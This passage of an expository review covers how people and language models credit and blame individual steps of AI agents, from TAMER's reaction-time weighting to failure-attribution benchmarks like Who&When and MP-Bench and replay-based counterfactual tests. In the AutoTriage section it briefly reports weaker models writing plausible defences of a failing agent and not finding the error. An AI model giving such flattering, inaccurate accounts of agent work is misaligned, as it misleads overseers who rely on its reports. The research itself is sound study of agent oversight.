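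The order of days with and without the cause matters too. In most of the phone studies the cause came and went at random, but people who start a new medicine usually take it every day from then on. Zhang and Rottman (2023) studied this pattern, in which the cause is absent for a while and then present, in *Causal learning with interrupted time series data*. According to Rottman's summary, people judged poorly in some situations, and about as poorly when cases came in quick succession as when they came daily.

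All of these participants also knew from the beginning which causes to watch. Willett and Rottman note that in ordinary life people often start from a problem, such as a bad night's sleep, and only then look for its cause. The person with the stomach ache had no reason to pay special attention to lunch, and by the evening they have to recall it along with everything else they ate and drank that day. No experiment with delays of hours has yet tested how well people do that.

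## How people credit and blame the steps of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending an email. People often can't tell whether the task went well until it ends, so anyone who wants to improve the agent has to work out which steps helped and which did harm.

Some people credit or blame an agent's steps while they watch it act. They have to respond quickly because the agent carries on while they decide. Others read a *trace*, the written record of the agent's steps, after the agent has finished. They can look back at any step instead of relying on memory, but dozens of steps may separate an error from the failure it caused.

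### Feedback while the agent acts

In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict the signal each action would earn in each situation, and chooses the action with the best predicted signal.

By the time the person signals, the agent may have taken several more steps. TAMER therefore divides each signal among the recent steps, using an assumption about how long people take to respond. As *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains, a step's share is the probability that the step fell within the expected human delay. If a step began *s* seconds before the signal and ended *e* seconds before it, its share is

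c = F(s) − F(e)

where F(x) is the probability that a person responds within x seconds.

*Deep TAMER* (2017), which combined the method with a neural network to learn a bowling video game, compared two assumptions about the delay. One treats every delay between 0.28 and 4 seconds as equally likely. The other uses a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and an average of 0.56 seconds. Gong and colleagues also use a gamma distribution for the delay between a cause and its outcome. The table shows how each assumption would divide one signal if the agent took one step a second.

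| When the agent took the step | Share, any delay from 0.28 to 4 seconds | Share, gamma distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 seconds before the signal | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 1–2 seconds before | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2–3 seconds before | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 3–4 seconds before | 0.27 | less than 0.01 |

With the gamma distribution, a signal of +1 counts as +0.87 for the latest step and +0.12 for the one before. The correction matters more when the agent acts faster. At ten steps a second, the latest step gets only 5% of the credit, and the largest share, 13%, goes to the step the agent took between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds before the signal.

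These delays are short because trainers do not wait for the outcome. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) points out that they judge an action by the long-term effects they expect it to have. The delay is only the time they need to judge the action and press a button.

TAMER therefore corrects for the trainer's reaction time but relies on the trainer to judge what caused the outcome. Suppose a robot takes a wrong turn and gets stuck 20 seconds later. A trainer who recognises the mistake at once can signal in time, but one who notices only when the robot gets stuck will press "bad" too late, and the program will apply the signal to the last few seconds instead of the turn. A person in a key-press experiment makes the same mistake by looking for a flash only within a fixed time after each press.

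Later systems still divided each reward among the agent's most recent steps, but changed other parts of the method. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a successor called VI-TAMER chose actions for the total reward they would eventually bring, whereas the original considered only the next signal. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) studied the trainer's tone of voice, and its agent used a gamma distribution to divide the rewards. If an agent pauses for approval before an important action, the person's reaction time no longer matters, but they still have to foresee what the action will do.

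### Decisive errors

Someone reading a finished trace avoids the time pressure but must decide what to look for. *Fault Localization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Pachedzhiev, 2026) gives an example. A user asks for an evening martial arts class within a five-minute walk of the New York Stock Exchange. A coordinating agent sends a web-browsing agent to search (step 2). The browsing agent overlooks the limit and reports a class that is 12 to 15 minutes away (step 3). The coordinator accepts the report (step 4) and gives the class as its answer (step 5). The user sees the failure at step 5, but the browsing agent made the error at step 3.

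*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed traces from 127 systems of this kind. Each trace is labeled with the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it made the error. The paper defines the *decisive error step* as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the martial arts example, the coordinator could also have saved the task at step 4 by checking the distance, but step 3 is the decisive error step because it came first.

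Applying this definition requires a singular causal judgment about what would have happened in one particular run if one step had been different. Some failures have no decisive error by this definition. If an agent makes two unrelated mistakes and either alone would have made the answer wrong, correcting only one of them still leaves it wrong, just as the bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's rock.

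The experts who labelled Who&When went through several rounds until they agreed on one answer for each trace. They judged, without rerunning the agents, what a correction would have done. Pachedzhiev counts an average of 51.6 steps and a maximum of 130 in the 58 traces from the hand-built system. The other 126 traces, from systems assembled by an algorithm, are shorter.

### How often automatic methods find the step

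When Who&When appeared, the best automatic method found the decisive step 14.2% of the time. That is close to the result of random guessing, according to the comparison in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the figures from that comparison and a result from *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

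| Method | Right step, 58 hand-built traces | Right step, 126 algorithm-built traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Language model reads the whole trace at once | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Language model reads one step at a time | 6.9% | 17.8% |
| StepFinder (Zhu and colleagues) | 23.0% | 29.6% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | 32.8% | 50.0% |

EMFA, from October 2026, first identifies which earlier steps each step took information from. It then follows these links back from the failure to find where an error entered and whether a later step corrected it. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

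The lead over the previous best method is small. On the hand-built traces it is 3.45 percentage points, or two traces out of 58. The scores also depend on the setup. *DeFA* (2026) reports that reading one step at a time finds the exact step in 22–27% of all 184 traces, higher than in the table, and comes within three steps of it in about 60%. The 60% figure overstates the method's accuracy, because many traces are so short that three steps either way covers most of their steps.

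StepFinder corrects for a tendency to blame late steps. Zhu and colleagues write that models which score each step mainly on its own content tend to choose an odd step near the end, even though the oddity often results from an earlier mistake. They therefore lower a step's score slightly the later it comes. Without this adjustment, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 27.0% on one dataset and from 23.0% to 20.1% on the other.

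A method can score well without tracing the error to its result. *Who&When Pro*, a larger set published in 2026, contains 12,326 failures whose cause is known because the researchers replayed a successful run up to some point and then introduced one error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that these errors often looked different from the steps around them. In two of the agent systems, a simple program that scored the wording of each step separately picked the faulty step in 95–100% of traces. On one of those systems it was right every time, while the language model GPT-4.1, which read whole traces, was right 58.8% of the time.

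### When experts disagree

Who&When's labels don't show whether the experts disagreed before reaching consensus. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreement is often legitimate. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. They blame different steps because they have different ideas of a correct run.

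MP-Bench is a data set built to preserve these differences. Three specialists, each with at least five years of experience in AI, independently read 289 failed traces. They marked whether each step had helped cause the failure. If it had, they explained why and described what the agent should have done.

Each specialist spent about 31 minutes on a trace from a hand-built system, which averaged 33 steps, and about 14 minutes on one from an automatically built system, which averaged 8. The whole set took about 346 hours.

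| Specialists who blamed the step | Share of all blamed steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| Only one | 56.1% |

These shares imply that when one specialist blamed a step, a second specialist blamed the same step only about 48% of the time. But In and colleagues let the specialists mark as many steps as they liked and did not ask them for the earliest decisive error, so two people who agreed on the main mistake could still differ about several minor ones. The figures therefore show that experts list different faults, but probably overstate how often they would disagree about the worst one.

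In and colleagues also tested language models on MP-Bench. They ran each model three times, ranked steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared this ranking with the specialists'. The best model scored 0.44 on the hand-built traces and 0.79 on the automatic ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models by accepting only one answer. That may be part of the explanation, but a score of 0.44 still leaves much room for improvement on the hand-built traces, which are longer.

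People can disagree about an agent's steps even when they don't have to trace causes. In *VeriLA* (2025), crowd workers judged whether an agent had failed at each small part of a school mathematics problem. All three workers agreed on only 973 of 1,975 parts, and their kappa (κ), a measure of agreement, was 0.41.

Kappa (κ) is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two people each answer "failed" in 70% of cases, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, with both saying "failed" in 49% of cases and "did not fail" in 9%. A κ of 0.41 would then mean that they agreed about 75% of the time, and a κ of 0.84 about 93%.

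### Blaming the agent or the task

People agree much better when asked the broader question of whether a software-writing agent failed a test because of its own mistake or because the task was unclear or the test was broken. In 2026, Hu, Shukla and Huang had people sort failures this way, and their paper *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a κ of 0.929 on one set of programming tasks. Another version of the paper, covering two sets of tasks and 158 annotations, gives κ above 0.84.

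The same work introduces AutoTriage, in which a language model investigates each failure by running the code and the tests. Its best version reached a κ of about 0.83 on the programming tasks, roughly 90% of the agreement between people. Weaker models tended to blame the task. Hu and colleagues write that these models produced plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for what went wrong.

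*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tested agents in several languages, is consistent with this. Human reviewers confirmed 84 of 91 automatic verdicts (92.3%) that the agent was at fault. But the reviewers saw each verdict before judging it, which probably raised the agreement.

These studies used different tasks and raters from MP-Bench, so they can't show exactly how much the broader question helped. But the broader question is easier in two ways. Raters choose between a few answers instead of dozens of steps, and they don't have to trace an error through everything the agent did afterwards. For example, an unclear instruction is there from the start, and a broken test can be checked directly.

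### Re-running a trace with one step changed

By definition, whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. When the agent's environment is a computer program, researchers can often test this by restoring the state just before the suspected step, replacing the agent's action with a better one, and letting the agent continue. If it now succeeds, the step made a difference.

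A single success is weak evidence of what caused it, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) notes that a sensible action can also fail by bad luck, so a failure by itself does not prove that the decision before it was wrong. The remedy is a control that differs only in the supposed cause, as in Shanks and Pearson's key-press experiment.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) included such a control in a test of whether language models can diagnose agents' failures. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, for example calculating compensation for late deliveries. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps, and proposed one replacement action per run. The program restored the shop to its earlier state, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. It then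 did the same with the agent's original action. Each diagnosis was scored by the difference between the two success rates.

In the control, the program chose a step at random and repeated the original action, and the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. After subtracting such recoveries, the best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model's correction worked.

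In one 44-step run, the agent failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models disagreed about what to change, and three of their answers show that the choice mattered.

| Step changed | New action | Successes with the new action | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Issue a different refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
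| 43 | Send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Correcting step 43 worked best, and changing step 34 also helped. Changing step 42, just before step 43, made things worse. Under the earliest-step rule, step 34 would be the decisive error, but changing step 43 would be a better way to repair the run. With five attempts each, the gap between 3 and 5 successes could be chance.

Re-running an agent's task can confirm that a step mattered without settling which step deserves the blame. It also shows that agreement between models is an imperfect guide to which step to correct. When a model chose the step that most other models chose, its correction raised the success rate by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for other choices. But the model that agreed most often with the others ranked only eighth at repairing the runs.

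Many agent failures have no single harmful step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. In 596 failed runs, they used replay to look for an action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent simply stopped too soon. Labels for such runs conventionally mark the step where the agent gave up. As a result, a rule that always blames the last step matched the label 67–96% of the time in their data, even though it ignores what happened in the run. On the failures where replay confirmed a harmful action, the rule did about as well as chance.

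The restored state also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the state at 24 points and continued from copies. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. When they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The mismatches never changed the final result in this test, but it used a fixed set of correct actions and no language model, so their effect on a real agent is unknown.

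Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn against correcting only the record that the agent sees. If an agent cancelled the wrong order at step 10, correcting the record at step 20 leaves the order cancelled. To measure the full effect of the mistake, researchers have to restart the agent from a point before the mistake.

Canale and Soulis used the same scoring to compare diagnosis after the fact with supervision during the run. The agent paused before every irreversible action, and a supervising model could replace one action per run without knowing how the run would end. Four models did both jobs on the same 62 failures, and three showed no reliable difference between the two. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it read the finished trace and by 30.6 points when it supervised. In 40% of the runs it stepped in earlier than the step it later blamed, and it usually had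 the agent read something more instead of correcting the action, so the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards.

All the diagnosticians and supervisors in that test were language models. The method could score a person's diagnosis just as well, but there seem to be no published results for people.

### The distance between an error and its result

The most direct test of whether distance misleads human raters would keep the error the same, vary how many steps pass before the failure becomes visible, and measure how often people find the error. No published study seems to have done this. Who&When and MP-Bench use experts' judgments as the correct answers, so they cannot measure how accurate those experts were. Liao and colleagues compared automatic methods, not human raters, on short and long traces, and a long trace does not always have many steps between the error and the failure.

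*Who&When Pro* offers one way to build the test, since its researchers know where each error is. The test should avoid a flaw that Xu and Gao's audit found in one of the systems, where the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the introduced error in 310 of 311 traces. A person could learn to look for that gap and find the error however far it was from the outcome.

Applying the laboratory findings on delay to people who rate AI agents is a matter of inference until someone tests it. Fading memory and miscounting should affect readers of a trace less, because they can look back at any step. Someone watching a live agent is more like the participants who watched an animated finger press a button, so a delay of a few seconds between an action and its result could plausibly lower the credit they give the action. Nobody seems to have checked this with people training agents.

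Intervening events probably make it harder to judge cause, both for people who read an agent's trace and for people who watch it work. In Lagnado and Speekenbrink's earthquake experiment, waves that didn't cause earthquakes affected ratings when they came between the cause and the outcome, while doubling the delay did not. If the same holds for traces, ten plausible steps between an error and a failure should impair judgments more than ten minutes of waiting for one slow program. But those participants saw each kind of wave many times and judged which kind causes earthquakes, whereas a rater has to decide which step caused a single failure.

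The studies of blame suggest two opposite errors. People tended to blame the first event when each event brought about the next, as steps in a trace often do, but the last event when the events were independent. It is unclear which tendency would be stronger in someone reading a trace, where the steps depend on one another but the failure appears at the end. StepFinder corrects a bias toward late steps, but that bias is in models, so it is not evidence about people.

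Knowing how the agent works should help, as knowing about the energy-saving bulb did. A rater who knows that the coordinating agent never checks the browsing agent's reports will expect an early mistake to show up only in the final answer, while a rater who doesn't know this may blame the final answer itself. MP-Bench can't be used to test this because all three of its annotators were specialists.
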